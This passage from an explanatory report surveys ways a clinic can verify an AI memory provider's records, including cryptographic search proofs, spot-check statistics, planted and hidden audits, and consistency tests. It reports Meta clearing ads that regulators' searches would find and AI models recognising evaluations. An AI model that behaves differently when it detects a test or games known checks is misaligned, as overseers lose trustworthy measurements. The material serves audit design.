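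They also timed proofs for two standard collections of a million embeddings, with settings chosen either for accurate search or for cheap proofs:

| Collection | Setting | Lists searched | Time to prove one answer | Searches with the nearest record in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT1M (128 numbers each) | Accurate | 64 of 8,192 | 29 seconds | 96% |
| SIFT1M | Cheap to prove | 8 of 1,024 | 6 seconds | 87% |
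| GIST1M (960 numbers each) | Accurate | 64 of 8,192 | 264 seconds | 52% |
| GIST1M | Cheap to prove | 4 of 512 | 13 seconds | 42% |

The two settings that search only four or eight lists took less time than the 24 seconds for the store with 65,536 slots, even though they scored twice as many slots. The circuit has to compute a separate set of tables for each list, and the search in the smaller store covered 64 lists.

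The last column matters more to a clinic. On GIST1M with the low-compute setting, the search left the closest record out of its top 100 more than half the time, and every one of those answers would have had a valid proof. An ordinary version of the same compressed index did no better, so the proof system didn't cause the misses. A valid proof shows that the provider searched as promised, which is a much weaker claim than that the provider found the right records.

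Other groups soon published faster systems or proofs for other kinds of search. *zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proved a search through a widely used type of graph index, holding a million embeddings, in 50 seconds on a single processor thread. *VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) took 96 seconds for a 37 GB dataset. *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proved searches over 32 million SIFT embeddings in 5.9 seconds and over 8 million longer embeddings in 11.6 seconds. Its search scores each candidate on its full embedding instead of a compressed code, which removes one source of missed records. Verification took 0.6 to 1.5 seconds, much longer than with V3DB but short enough for checking a disputed answer.

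### Authenticated search, SQL proofs and trusted hardware

Checking becomes much faster if the client may see part of the index. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an honest data owner links each embedding to its near neighbours in a graph, signs a fingerprint of the graph and gives everything to the provider. A search starts at a fixed entry point and moves from neighbour to neighbour toward the question's embedding. The provider returns the part of the graph it visited, and the client repeats the search on that part. The client rejects the answer if this search needs a record that the provider left out.

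In the simplest version, the provider has to send every embedding it compared with the question. These embeddings made up 93% of the 77.6 MB of evidence for one search over a million embeddings of 3,072 numbers. Zhou and colleagues send a short commitment to each embedding instead. This works because the squared distance between a record x and a question q is

‖x − q‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖q‖² − 2⟨x, q⟩

where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x and ⟨x, q⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching numbers. The client knows q, and the owner has signed ‖x‖, so the provider has to prove only the inner product. One proof covers all the visited records at once. It adds up their embeddings with random weights and proves the inner product of that total, which will almost certainly be wrong if any single one was.

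With a compressed index, a search for 400 results took 0.52 seconds, including transfer and verification, compared with 1.5 seconds for an earlier method with the same compression. The largest collection tested had 200 million embeddings. However, the client sees the identifiers, links and vector lengths of the records that the search visited. The owner must also build the signed index, which took about 5.5 times as long as with the earlier method. The clinic could be the honest owner only if it computed the embeddings and built the index itself, and many clinics buy an AI system to avoid that work.

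Similarity search returns a set number of close matches, so it can't answer "list every patient on warfarin". That request needs a query that returns every record meeting a condition, such as one written in SQL, the standard language for databases. A proof for such a query also shows that the answer is complete, at least relative to the snapshot, because the circuit tests every row and the provider can't leave out matching patients. When a query combines two tables, Gu and colleagues' system also proves that the rows it left out have no match in the other table.

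Their proofs took 161 to 313 seconds to generate for three standard test queries on a main table of 60,000 rows, and less than a second to verify. Proving time grew roughly in proportion to the data, and one query went from 180 seconds to 683 when the table grew to 240,000 rows. Two years later, Namboothiry, Shirzad and colleagues (2026) reported an average proving time of 55 seconds for a database of a million rows, with 32 milliseconds to verify. Their system, TruthTable, can prove answers to 17 of the 22 queries in the benchmark that both groups used. *VerfGraph* (2026) does the same for databases that store records as a network of links. These methods would suit a clinic whose system keeps doses and allergies in tables beside the embeddings, but they don't help with facts that exist only in free text.

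The clinic could also rely on a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor designed to prevent the machine's owner from observing or altering it. The chip signs a measurement of the program it is running, so the clinic can confirm that the program is the agreed search software. The signature covers only the program, so the program must still check the records it loads against a commitment. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) uses such hardware to make document retrieval confidential and auditable.

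Qiu and colleagues object that this moves trust to the chip maker and its signing service, and assumes that nothing leaks through side channels such as timing. The provider also has to run every search in the protected environment, even if nobody ever disputes it. Gu and colleagues add that a program's pattern of activity can expose sensitive data, and that hiding the pattern takes extra computation.

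| Method | What the client sees besides the answer | Cost | Whom or what the client has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge similarity search, as in Qiu and colleagues | The search settings | 6 to 264 seconds per challenged answer for a million records | The cryptography |
| Authenticated search, as in Zhou and colleagues | Identifiers, links and vector lengths along the search path | About half a second for 400 results from a million records | The cryptography and the owner who built the index |
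| SQL proofs, as in Namboothiry and colleagues | The structure of the query | 55 seconds on average for a million rows | The cryptography |
| Trusted hardware | The signed measurement of the program | Protected hardware for every search | The chip maker, its signing service and the absence of leaks |

None of these methods necessarily hides the question from the provider. Private information retrieval, as in *PIR-RAG* (2025), aims to do so. According to Yaluhin's survey *SoK* (2026), no design yet keeps the whole process confidential from query to answer.

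### What a valid proof establishes

V3DB proves only that a snapshot matching the commitment exists, and that the published procedure, run on that snapshot with the given embedding as the question, returns exactly the given records. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes *input verification*, which confirms where information came from, from *output verification*, which confirms how it was processed. V3DB provides only output verification, so an answer that repeats the nurse's wrong blood group gets a valid proof, just as the record got a valid hash.

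The same goes for a missing record. A provider that has lost patient 61,207's penicillin allergy note can commit to the store without it and pass every challenge. A provider that still has the note can sabotage the index before committing to it, for example by putting the note in a list far from any question about allergies, so that the search never reaches it. V3DB doesn't prove that the provider built the snapshot properly.

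Gu and colleagues solve this with an auditor whom both sides trust. The auditor reads the raw database, checks that it is authentic, and confirms that it produces the published commitment. An auditor can't read embeddings, but if the clinic has kept a log of its inputs, the auditor can run the logged texts through the same embedding model and compare the results with the store. A consolidated store would be harder to audit because its texts no longer match the log.

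V3DB also takes the question's embedding as given. If the provider's software computes the embedding of "Is Ana allergic to any antibiotics?", it could substitute the embedding of a different question and prove that it searched correctly for that one. The clinic can prevent this by computing the embedding itself, if it has access to the embedding model. Qiu and colleagues point to separate systems that prove neural network computations, which could cover this step. Like a memory checker, V3DB's proof doesn't cover what the language model writes from the records.

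Somebody also has to decide which commitment is current. Monday's commitment stays valid forever, so a provider that restores Monday's backup can still prove Monday's dose on Tuesday. Qiu and colleagues leave this decision to the application, which might use signed bulletins or a public log like the ones for website certificates. Gu and colleagues suggest publishing commitments on a blockchain. Either would show the clinic the latest commitment, but that can still be out of date. V3DB's provider has to prepare a new snapshot whenever the records change, which took from 39 seconds to 76 minutes for a million records in the tests. If the provider did this every night, an allergy that staff reported at nine in the morning would be missing from every proved answer until the next day. The clinic would need another way to look up the day's updates, such as its own log.

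A provider can also refuse to answer, or refuse to prove an answer it gave. V3DB doesn't prevent this, so the clinic's contract should set a deadline for proofs and treat a missing proof as a failed one. The clinic has to decide how often to challenge. If it receives 500 answers a day, proving all of them on a server like the one in the tests would take less than an hour at six seconds per proof. At 264 seconds per proof, it would take almost 37 hours, so the clinic could challenge only some of them.

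## The statistics of spot checks, planted records and hidden audits

A clinic that compares 299 randomly chosen records with the truth and finds no errors can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of its records are wrong. The same number is enough whether the store holds 100,000 records or 100 million. Unlike a hash or a proof, this check can also catch the nurse's wrong blood group. But random checks reveal little about rare errors, and they can mislead badly if the provider knows which records the clinic will check.

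### How many records to check

Suppose that a share p of the records is wrong. A record picked at random is right with probability 1 − p, so n random checks all pass with probability

(1 − p)^n

For 95% confidence of catching an error rate of p, the clinic needs enough checks to bring this down to 5%. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the clinic needs 299 checks. For p = 0.1%, it needs 2,995. As a rule of thumb, n is about 3/p, because ln(0.05) is close to −3.

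By the same rule, if n random checks find no errors, the clinic can rule out an error rate above about 3/n. If it had picked its 5,000 questions to store A at random, 5,000 right answers would rule out a rate above about 0.06%. Up to about 60 of 100,000 records could still be wrong, including patient 61,207's.

"95% confidence" means that a store with 1% of its records wrong would pass all 299 checks only 5% of the time. The chance that a store that passes is good need not be 95%, because it also depends on how common bad stores are to begin with. If the clinic had made only 30 checks, a store with 1% errors would have passed 74% of the time, so a clean result would be hardly any evidence.

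The clinic can also make the opposite mistake and reject a good store. If it makes 299 checks and rejects a store for any error, it will reject a store with a 0.1% error rate about 26% of the time. It could instead make 473 checks and allow one error, which still catches a 1% error rate 95% of the time but rejects the better store only 8% of the time. Cen and Alur compare the choice between these two mistakes to a legal presumption, in which whoever wants to overturn the starting assumption must supply the evidence. A clinic whose patients could die from a wrong record should presume that the store is bad until the checks show otherwise.

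### Errors that a uniform sample misses

The formula gives all errors equal weight, but a missing penicillin allergy is more serious than a wrong phone number. Suppose five patients' allergies are missing from the store. With 299 random checks, the clinic has a 1.5% chance of finding at least one of the five, and with 2,995 checks, a 14% chance. To have a 95% chance of finding one particular wrong record, it would have to check 95,000 of the 100,000.

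The clinic is more likely to find serious errors if it checks the records where they would occur. Its log lists 8,412 patients with a penicillin allergy. Drawing its 299 checks from that list raises the chance of finding at least one of the five missing allergies from 1.5% to 17%. The list has to come from the log, because a list from the store would leave out the patients whose allergies the store has lost. For the same reason, the clinic should draw any sample from its own register of patients.

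Errors can also cluster. Suppose the clinic took over a small practice with 400 patients, and the transfer garbled half of their records. Only 0.2% of the clinic's records would then be wrong, and 299 random checks would have a 45% chance of finding an error. Even if one turned up, the clinic might take it for an isolated slip. Five random checks among the 400 transferred patients would have a 97% chance of finding an error.

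The clinic can address this by sampling each group separately, but a full guarantee for each group needs a full sample from each, so twenty groups at 299 checks each would take 5,980 checks. The clinic also has to choose the right groups in advance. Obvious choices are the practice a patient came from and the date of the last update, since a faulty software release would damage the records it touched in a particular week. In a store that consolidates its records, the clinic could also group patients by how often their records have changed, because each rewrite can lose information. But nobody can list every grouping that might matter, and a cluster that cuts across all of the clinic's groups is as hard to find as before.

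### Where the known answers come from

Each check needs ground truth, and the clinic has four main places to get it.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's log of inputs | Updates that the store lost or changed | Mistakes that staff made when they typed the update |
| Paper originals, such as laboratory reports | Typing mistakes as well as losses | Mistakes on the paper, and anything that has changed since |
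| The patient | Current doses, and allergies that nobody wrote down | Facts that the patient has forgotten or never knew |
| A fresh measurement, such as a new blood test | Errors in every earlier record | Past values and events |

A script can compare the store with the log, so the clinic can run thousands of those checks. Checks against the other sources take staff time. At five minutes each, 299 checks take about 25 hours and 2,995 take about 250, and a blood test takes longer than five minutes. It makes sense to check many records against the log and keep the slower methods for a few hundred patients.

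The provider must not have access to the originals. At the insurer Equity Funding, for example, auditors trusted paper files that staff had forged for them.

Patients are independent of the provider, but some won't answer the phone. If the clinic replaces them with others who do, its sample represents only people who answer the phone and may miss the very ill. It is better to keep trying the original names and count the unresolved ones as possible errors.

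The known answers may also be wrong. If 1% of the paper originals contain a mistake, even a perfect store will produce about three mismatches in 299 checks. Staff therefore have to investigate every mismatch before attributing it to the store. Mistakes that the store and the source share, like the nurse's wrong blood group in the log, are worse because they produce no mismatch.

### Planted records

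So far the clinic has assumed that the provider answers checks the same way it answers other queries. But the provider might falsify some answers to make the store look better. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, examining outputs alone didn't expose such answers. A planted record can expose them because the clinic already knows the right answer.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give a formula for how often planted queries catch a cheat:

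P(detection) = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Here n is the number of queries in the audit, m is the number of answers the provider falsifies, k is the number of planted queries, and q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a planted query. If the provider can't tell planted queries from the others, it falsifies its answer to any given one with probability m/n. Recognition lowers this to qm/n. The provider falsifies none of its answers to the k planted queries with probability (1 − qm/n)^k, and otherwise the clinic catches it. With q = 1 and m/n = p, this is the spot-check formula again.

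Here is the chance of detection for 400 queries, 20 of them planted:

| Falsified answers | Provider recognises none (q = 1) | Recognises half (q = 0.5) | Recognises 90% (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 5% |
| 40 | 88% | 64% | 18% |

Planted queries are good at exposing a provider that cheats a lot but often miss one that cheats a little. Whether that is good enough depends on how much a few false answers matter. When a clinic estimates the share of wrong records, two false answers out of 400 change the estimate by half a percentage point. That error would be tolerable if the true rate were 10%, but not if it were 0.5%.

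The clinic can plant either an invented patient or a real one whose record it has verified. An invented patient tests the whole route, from the first update through any consolidation to the final answer. The clinic can give her a rare combination of drugs or an allergy that changes twice in a week. However, the clinic has to subtract her from its statistics, and she may be easy to spot because no laboratory or pharmacy mentions her. A verified real patient is much harder to recognise as a test, but the clinic can't change that patient's record to test the system.

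Planted records also become less effective with reuse. If staff ask about the same 20 patients on the first of every month, the provider can identify them from a list of recent questions alone. The clinic should keep replacing the planted records and ask about them at ordinary times, in the wording staff normally use.

### When the provider recognises the check

Regulators in Japan lost a useful test in this way. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints a December 2025 investigation by Horwitz, who had seen internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Anyone can search Meta's advertisements by keyword in its public Ad Library. In 2024, Meta realised that the Japanese authorities were using the library as a simple test of how well the company dealt with scams. Meta feared they would make it verify every advertiser's identity, which it estimated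 would cost about $2 billion worldwide and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

According to the documents, Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to one memo, they found fewer than 100 in the last week of the effort and none in its last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta then built keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

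Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that this was not misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He added that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. The deletions presumably saved some people in Japan from losing money. But a drop in the scam ads found by searches shows a similar drop across the platform only if the searches are a fair sample of all ads, and they stopped being one when Meta began removing the scam ads they returned. A search for a celebrity on the list could find nothing while scams that used other names continued. Another internal document, from December 2024, estimated that Meta's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day worldwide.

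This happened without anyone falsifying a search result. The library correctly showed that the ads were gone, so a cryptographic proof that it had searched properly would have been valid. If a memory provider did the same with the records that staff often check, the clinic's measured error rate would fall toward zero while the real one hardly changed.

The AI system may also recognise a check. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to a Chinese news report on it, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was facing an evaluation. This matters to a clinic only if it changes the answers. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive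 choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, but objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or by how much. These were tests of conduct, not of stored records, but they are a good reason not to assume that q is 1.

### Hiding the audit among other questions

Godinot and colleagues cite the Ad Library as an example of what goes wrong when the audited company can see the auditor's queries. They designed a protocol, R²esPIR, that hides the queries in fairness audits of *classifiers*, models that answer yes/no questions such as whether a borrower will default. The auditor measures the *demographic parity gap*, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a "yes". The company passes if the gap is no larger than a tolerance ε.

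Cheating in an ordinary audit of this kind is easy. If the smaller group in the audit has n_min people, changing one person's answer moves that group's share by 1/n_min. To hide a gap of d, the provider therefore has to change at least

(d − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, a provider that is one percentage point over the limit has to change 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers. The table above gives 20 planted queries a 10% chance of catching it.

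R²esPIR works as follows:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large *candidate set* of people, such as 2,000.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers.
3. The auditor secretly picks 400 at random and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the 400 answers and decides whether the provider passes.

Step 3 uses *private information retrieval*, a way to fetch an item from a database while the database's owner learns nothing about which item it was. Suppose there are four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0, with a 1 in the position it wants, encrypts each number separately and sends the list to the provider. The encryption is *homomorphic*, so the provider can calculate with the encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The provider multiplies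 each of its answers by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results. The total, 0 + 0 + 1 + 0, equals the third answer. It is still encrypted, and only the auditor can decrypt it. The encryption includes randomness, so the provider can't tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1. It also uses every answer in the same way, so it can't tell which one the auditor wanted.

A real system arranges the answers in a grid and does most of the computation in advance. The version that Godinot and colleagues used, VeriSimplePIR, also lets the auditor check that each reply comes from the answers the provider committed to, so the provider can't change them during the audit. A query to a 128 KiB database, which holds about a million yes/no answers, took 1.1 milliseconds. At that speed, 400 queries take less than half a second. A query to an 8 GiB database took 3.6 seconds.

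### What hiding the queries achieves

A provider that doesn't know which 400 answers count has to change answers across all 2,000. It also needs a safety margin, because the gap in a random sample can be larger than the gap in the candidate set. The main theorem shows that the provider passes with probability at least 1 − δ if it changes

(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

answers, where d is now the gap in the candidate set, N_min is the size of the smaller group there, and n_min is still its size in the sample. The square root is the safety margin. For the one-point excess and a 95% chance of passing, the margin is 0.209, and the provider changes 220 answers instead of two.

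The theorem shows only that 220 changes are enough, though Godinot and colleagues present it as a proof that the protocol forces the provider to change many more answers. Fewer changes would also be enough. For groups in which about half the answers are "yes", a standard approximation suggests that about 84 changes give the provider a 95% chance, and about ten give it a 50% chance.

| Audit | Chance that the provider passes the fairness test | Answers changed | Chance that 20 planted queries catch it |
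|---|---|---|---|
| Queries visible | 100% | 2 of 400 | 10% |
| Queries hidden, changes from the theorem | At least 95% | 220 of 2,000 | 90% |
| Queries hidden, changes from the approximation | 95% | 84 of 2,000 | 58% |
| Queries hidden, provider gambles | 50% | 10 of 2,000 | 10% |

The last row has five times as many changed answers as the first, but they are spread over five times as many people, so planted queries are no more likely to hit one. Detection depends on the *share* of answers that the provider changes. A bigger candidate set doesn't raise that share by itself. The safety margin does, and the provider needs it only because it can't see the sample. If the queries are hidden, the provider must either accept a real risk of failing the test or add the margin and accept a larger risk of exposure.

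The experiments used classifiers trained on three real datasets. Godinot and colleagues measured each model's gap and set the tolerance at half of it. They then calculated how many answers a cheating provider would change and how likely planted queries would be to catch it. These are results from the formulas, with q = 0.8, and not from a contest between an actual cheat and an actual auditor. The figures for 50 planted queries include:

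| Dataset and groups | Original gap | Smaller group's share | Answers changed, visible and hidden | Chance of detection, visible and hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 16.4 points | 34% | 39 and 156 | 68% and 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 points | 19% | 20 and 79 | 44% and 68% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 2.8 points | 40% | 38 and 152 | 20% and 36% |
| HateDay (hate speech), language | 0.8 points | 8% | 7 and 26 | 1.5% and 2.8% |

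Hiding the queries often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but much of this increase comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. In all seven of their settings, the safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so the provider couldn't reach the margin even by removing the whole gap. They assumed that it would still remove the whole gap in the hidden audit, whereas it removed only half in the visible one. Removing the whole gap requires changing twice the share of answers, which raises the detection rate. A provider willing to accept more risk could change fewer answers in the hidden audit.

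The HateDay result also shows that 50 planted queries are almost useless when one group is very small, because a few changes are enough to fix that group's average. Godinot and colleagues recommend sampling groups of more equal size. They also warn that the provider knows who is in the candidate set, so it can treat those people differently from everyone else. Letting the auditor run the model on encrypted inputs would remove the need for a candidate set, but would take far more computation.

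### A hidden audit of stored records

The protocol is not specific to lending or hate speech, but it comes from work on classifiers, so applying it to a store of records is an inference. The candidate set could be the clinic's whole register. The provider would answer one fixed question, such as "What dose of warfarin does this patient take?", for all 100,000 patients and commit to the answers. The clinic would then secretly choose 299 of those answers and compare them with the truth. Because the candidate set would include every patient, the provider could no longer favour a selected few.

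Secrecy might help more here than in a fairness audit, which a lender can pass by changing answers arbitrarily. To pass this check, the provider has to find out the patients' real doses. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 answers are wrong. If the provider knows which 299 patients the clinic will check, it has to correct only about three answers to get a perfect score. If it doesn't know, it has to correct about 983, leaving about 17 wrong, to have a 95% chance of a perfect score.

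The clinic is entitled to know its own patients' doses, so it may not need private information retrieval for this. The provider can hand over all 100,000 answers, and the clinic can check 299 of them without telling anyone which. The provider must deliver the answers before it can learn which ones the clinic will check, and this order matters more than the cryptography. Private retrieval would be useful to an outsider such as the public health agency, which might have the right to inspect a few hundred records but not all of them.

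Either way, the provider knows that the 100,000 answers are for an audit. It could produce them with a better model or a slower search than it normally uses. To detect this, the clinic can compare them with answers that staff received during routine work, for patients whose records haven't changed since. Similarly, Godinot and colleagues list a provider's public service as a source of known answers for planted queries.

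The clinic could also skip the special audit and check answers from its daily traffic. If it receives 500 answers a day and checks ten of them against the truth, it reaches 299 checks in 30 days. The provider has no audit to prepare for, but the patients staff ask about are not a random sample of the register. The result therefore describes only the answers staff use, and the clinic has to add questions about randomly chosen patients to learn about the rest. The result is also an average over the month. If a fault spoils 1% of answers from the 29th day onward, only about 20 of the checks fall in that period, and there is a more than 80% chance that none of them finds a spoiled answer.

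## Experiments with checks that need no correct answers

A clinic can prove that its system has made an error without knowing the correct answers. If the system reports that 900 patients take at least 5 mg of warfarin and that 950 take at least 6 mg, one of those figures must be wrong, because everyone in the second group also belongs to the first. A rule like this, which several outputs must satisfy together, is called a *metamorphic relation*. Checking one doesn't require paper originals or phone calls to patients, so a script can run thousands of checks a night. Testers have used this method to find hundreds of silent errors in widely used databases, and many more in AI models. However, a system can pass every such check and still have lost the record of a patient's penicillin allergy.

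### Splitting one question into three

Databases suffer from *logic bugs*, which produce a wrong result without any error message. The obvious way to look for them is to run the same query on two different databases and compare the results. Cockroach Labs, which makes CockroachDB, couldn't get this to work. Manuel Rigger's conference slides, *finding bugs in database systems via query partitioning at oopsla 20* (2020), quote the company's explanation that CockroachDB and Postgres interpret some queries slightly differently.

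In 2020 Rigger and Zhendong Su proposed *ternary logic partitioning*, which needs only one database. In SQL, a condition can be true, false or unknown for a given row, and it is usually unknown because a field is empty. The tester asks separately for the rows where the condition is true, false and unknown. For any condition, the three results together must contain every row exactly once.

Here is the same check on the clinic's store, with two different faults:

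| Patients with | No fault | The search skips a patient | The store has lost an allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penicillin allergy | 8,412 | 8,411 | 8,411 |
| No penicillin allergy | 85,000 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| Nothing recorded either way | 6,588 | 6,588 | 6,589 |
| Total | 100,000 | 99,999 | 100,000 |

When the search skips a patient, the total falls one short of the clinic's register, so the clinic knows something is wrong even if it doesn't know how many patients are really allergic. The total doesn't reveal an allergy that the store itself has lost, because the patient moves to the third group and is still counted. The clinic should compare the lists of names as well as the totals, because one patient who appears twice can offset another who is missing.

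According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (2021), Rigger and Su found 175 bugs in MySQL, TiDB, SQLite, CockroachDB and other databases, and developers had fixed 125 of them. Only 77 were logic bugs, and the rest were crashes and error messages, which a tester would notice without checking any relation between query results. In one example from the slides, MySQL omitted a row that met the query's condition, so the three partitioned queries together returned fewer rows than the original query.

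A system that passes one relation can still fail another. In *Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing*, Zhang and Rigger (2025) replaced part of a query with the value it works out to. For instance, the clinic could ask for all patients who take more warfarin than average, then for the average, then for all patients who take more than that number. The first and last answers should match. This relation exposed 45 new bugs in five mature databases that other researchers had already tested heavily. Of these, 24 were logic bugs, and Zhang and Rigger judged that no earlier method could have detected 11 of them. *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Logic Bugs in DBMS Inner Join Optimizations* (2026) reports that a further set of relations, for queries that combine tables, exposed 27 new logic inconsistencies in four databases. These relations exposed few in PostgreSQL, CockroachDB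 or SQLite.

A system that relies on similarity search can't produce such lists, so it would fail the three-way split on the first night even if its records were intact. The clinic instead needs relations about single patients. For example, if the system reports that Ana takes warfarin, its list of Ana's medicines should include warfarin.

### Undoing an edit

An edit followed by its inverse should give back the original document. In April 2026, Microsoft researchers published DELEGATE-52, a benchmark built on this relation. It covers 52 kinds of work, from programming to crystallography and music notation, in 310 *environments*, each with a document and a handful of reversible edits. For the clinic, an edit might be "split this medication list into one file per ward", and its inverse "merge the ward files into one list in the original order". Splitting the list would lose the original order,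 so the instructions would also tell the model to record it in a separate file.

The model receives each instruction in a fresh session, along with the current files and some unrelated files that it should ignore. An edit and its inverse make one *round trip*, or two interactions. The main test chains ten round trips and then measures how much of the original content is left. Nobody has to write out what the document should look like after each step, which would have been a lot of work for 52 professions.

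Measuring how much of a document's content was left was hard. The researchers wrote a separate program for each kind of document to extract its content, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe. General-purpose methods, such as embeddings and language-model judges, were poor substitutes because they tended to rate a damaged document as close to the original. When the two documents had similar lengths, even the best judge's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the scores based on the extracted content. A clinic that tries round trips should compare doses and dates field by field.

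Of the 19 models, the best three were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. After 20 interactions, these three had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 80.9%. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly corrupted it. This is a problem for the clinic, because a count can reveal a missing patient but not a changed dose.

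The researchers also gave four OpenAI models tools for running code and handling files. All four did worse with the tools, by about 3 to 9 percentage points, even though a script can move a thousand rows without retyping any of them.

About 80% of the damage came from critical failures, which the researchers defined as round trips in which the score fell by at least 10 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one critical failure in 38% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 in 55%. So a clinic that tried a single run with Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably have seen no critical failure.

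Short runs were also a poor guide to long ones. If a model kept the same share of the content on every round trip, its score after 20 interactions would be its score after two, raised to the tenth power. Here is how that prediction compares with what GPT-5.4 did:

| GPT-5.4 | Score after 2 interactions | Predicted score after 20 | Actual score after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
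| Documents of 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) | 97.3% | 76% | 91.4% |
| Documents of 6,000 tokens | 98.7% | 88% | 72.3% |

The prediction is much too pessimistic for the first two rows and much too optimistic for the third. After one round trip, the longer documents even appeared slightly less damaged than the short ones. The damage continued past 20 interactions, and GPT-5.4's score fell below 60% when the researchers extended the main test to 100.

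These figures describe the models of spring 2026. GPT-4o, from November 2024, scored 14.7%, and GPT-5.4 came out only 16 months later, so newer models may well lose much less. But *DocOps* (2026), a different test with 210 document-editing tasks, found in July that performance fell substantially when agents had to keep track of a document over more steps.

Microsoft later published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19–34%, but at less than 1% on average for Python code. Microsoft describes the benchmark as a stress test with a simplified set of tools and says production systems can reduce the damage by checking their own work. Microsoft sells such systems, but the point is fair. A clinic whose provider checks every rewrite against the previous version should expect smaller losses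 than these.

The clinic shouldn't try round trips on its live records, because a failed one would leave them damaged. It could use invented patients or a copy instead. The test still covers only reversible edits. When an AI system merges "rash after amoxicillin" and "sister allergic to penicillin" into one note, no instruction can recover the two originals from that note alone.

### Judging a system that knows more than its judges

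Nobody at the clinic can say from memory whether an answer about one of 100,000 patients is right. Chess players have a similar problem with chess programs, which play so far above human level that no human can give the correct evaluation of a difficult position. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing such systems with rules of the form

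P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here the x's are inputs and f is the system. If the inputs are related by P, the right answers must be related by Q, even though nobody knows those answers. In the warfarin example, P is "the second dose limit is higher than the first" and Q is "the second count is no larger than the first". If the system's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong, but the rule doesn't identify which.

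The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In a position with no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating, but Leela's rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. Leela did much better when the two players' positions were swapped, failing by that margin in only 0.01% of 400,000 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it.

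Making the program stronger by giving it eight times as much search per position reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions to make the inconsistency worse, found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. A clinic could similarly start from questions that produce slightly inconsistent answers and vary their wording, instead of drawing fresh questions every night.

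Fluri and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events that had not happened yet. The last column of this table shows GPT-4's results when they told it to write down the opposite of each question and then answer both together.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations | GPT-4 told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
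| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Forecasts for a record or running total never go backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction fixed the system's performance on the rule it targeted but did not improve it on the other two. Performance on those two appeared to worsen by five question sets each, which could be chance. A provider that learns which relations the clinic uses could likewise tune its system to satisfy those without improving anything else. So relations, like planted records, are better kept secret and changed often.

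Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some violations might be due only to chance. Fluri and colleagues checked this by asking identical questions four times and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations in the rewording test. The clinic should also repeat identical questions before it attributes a mismatch to the wording or the store.

GPT-3.5-turbo was more consistent when it decided on bail from a short list of facts about a defendant. But for 78 of 1,560 defendants, it refused bail and then granted it when the researchers made the criminal record worse. The models tested are from 2023, and newer ones would probably do better on the easy rules. GPT-4 already did better on every rule in the table, but its improvement was by far the smallest on Bayes' rule, the most complex one.

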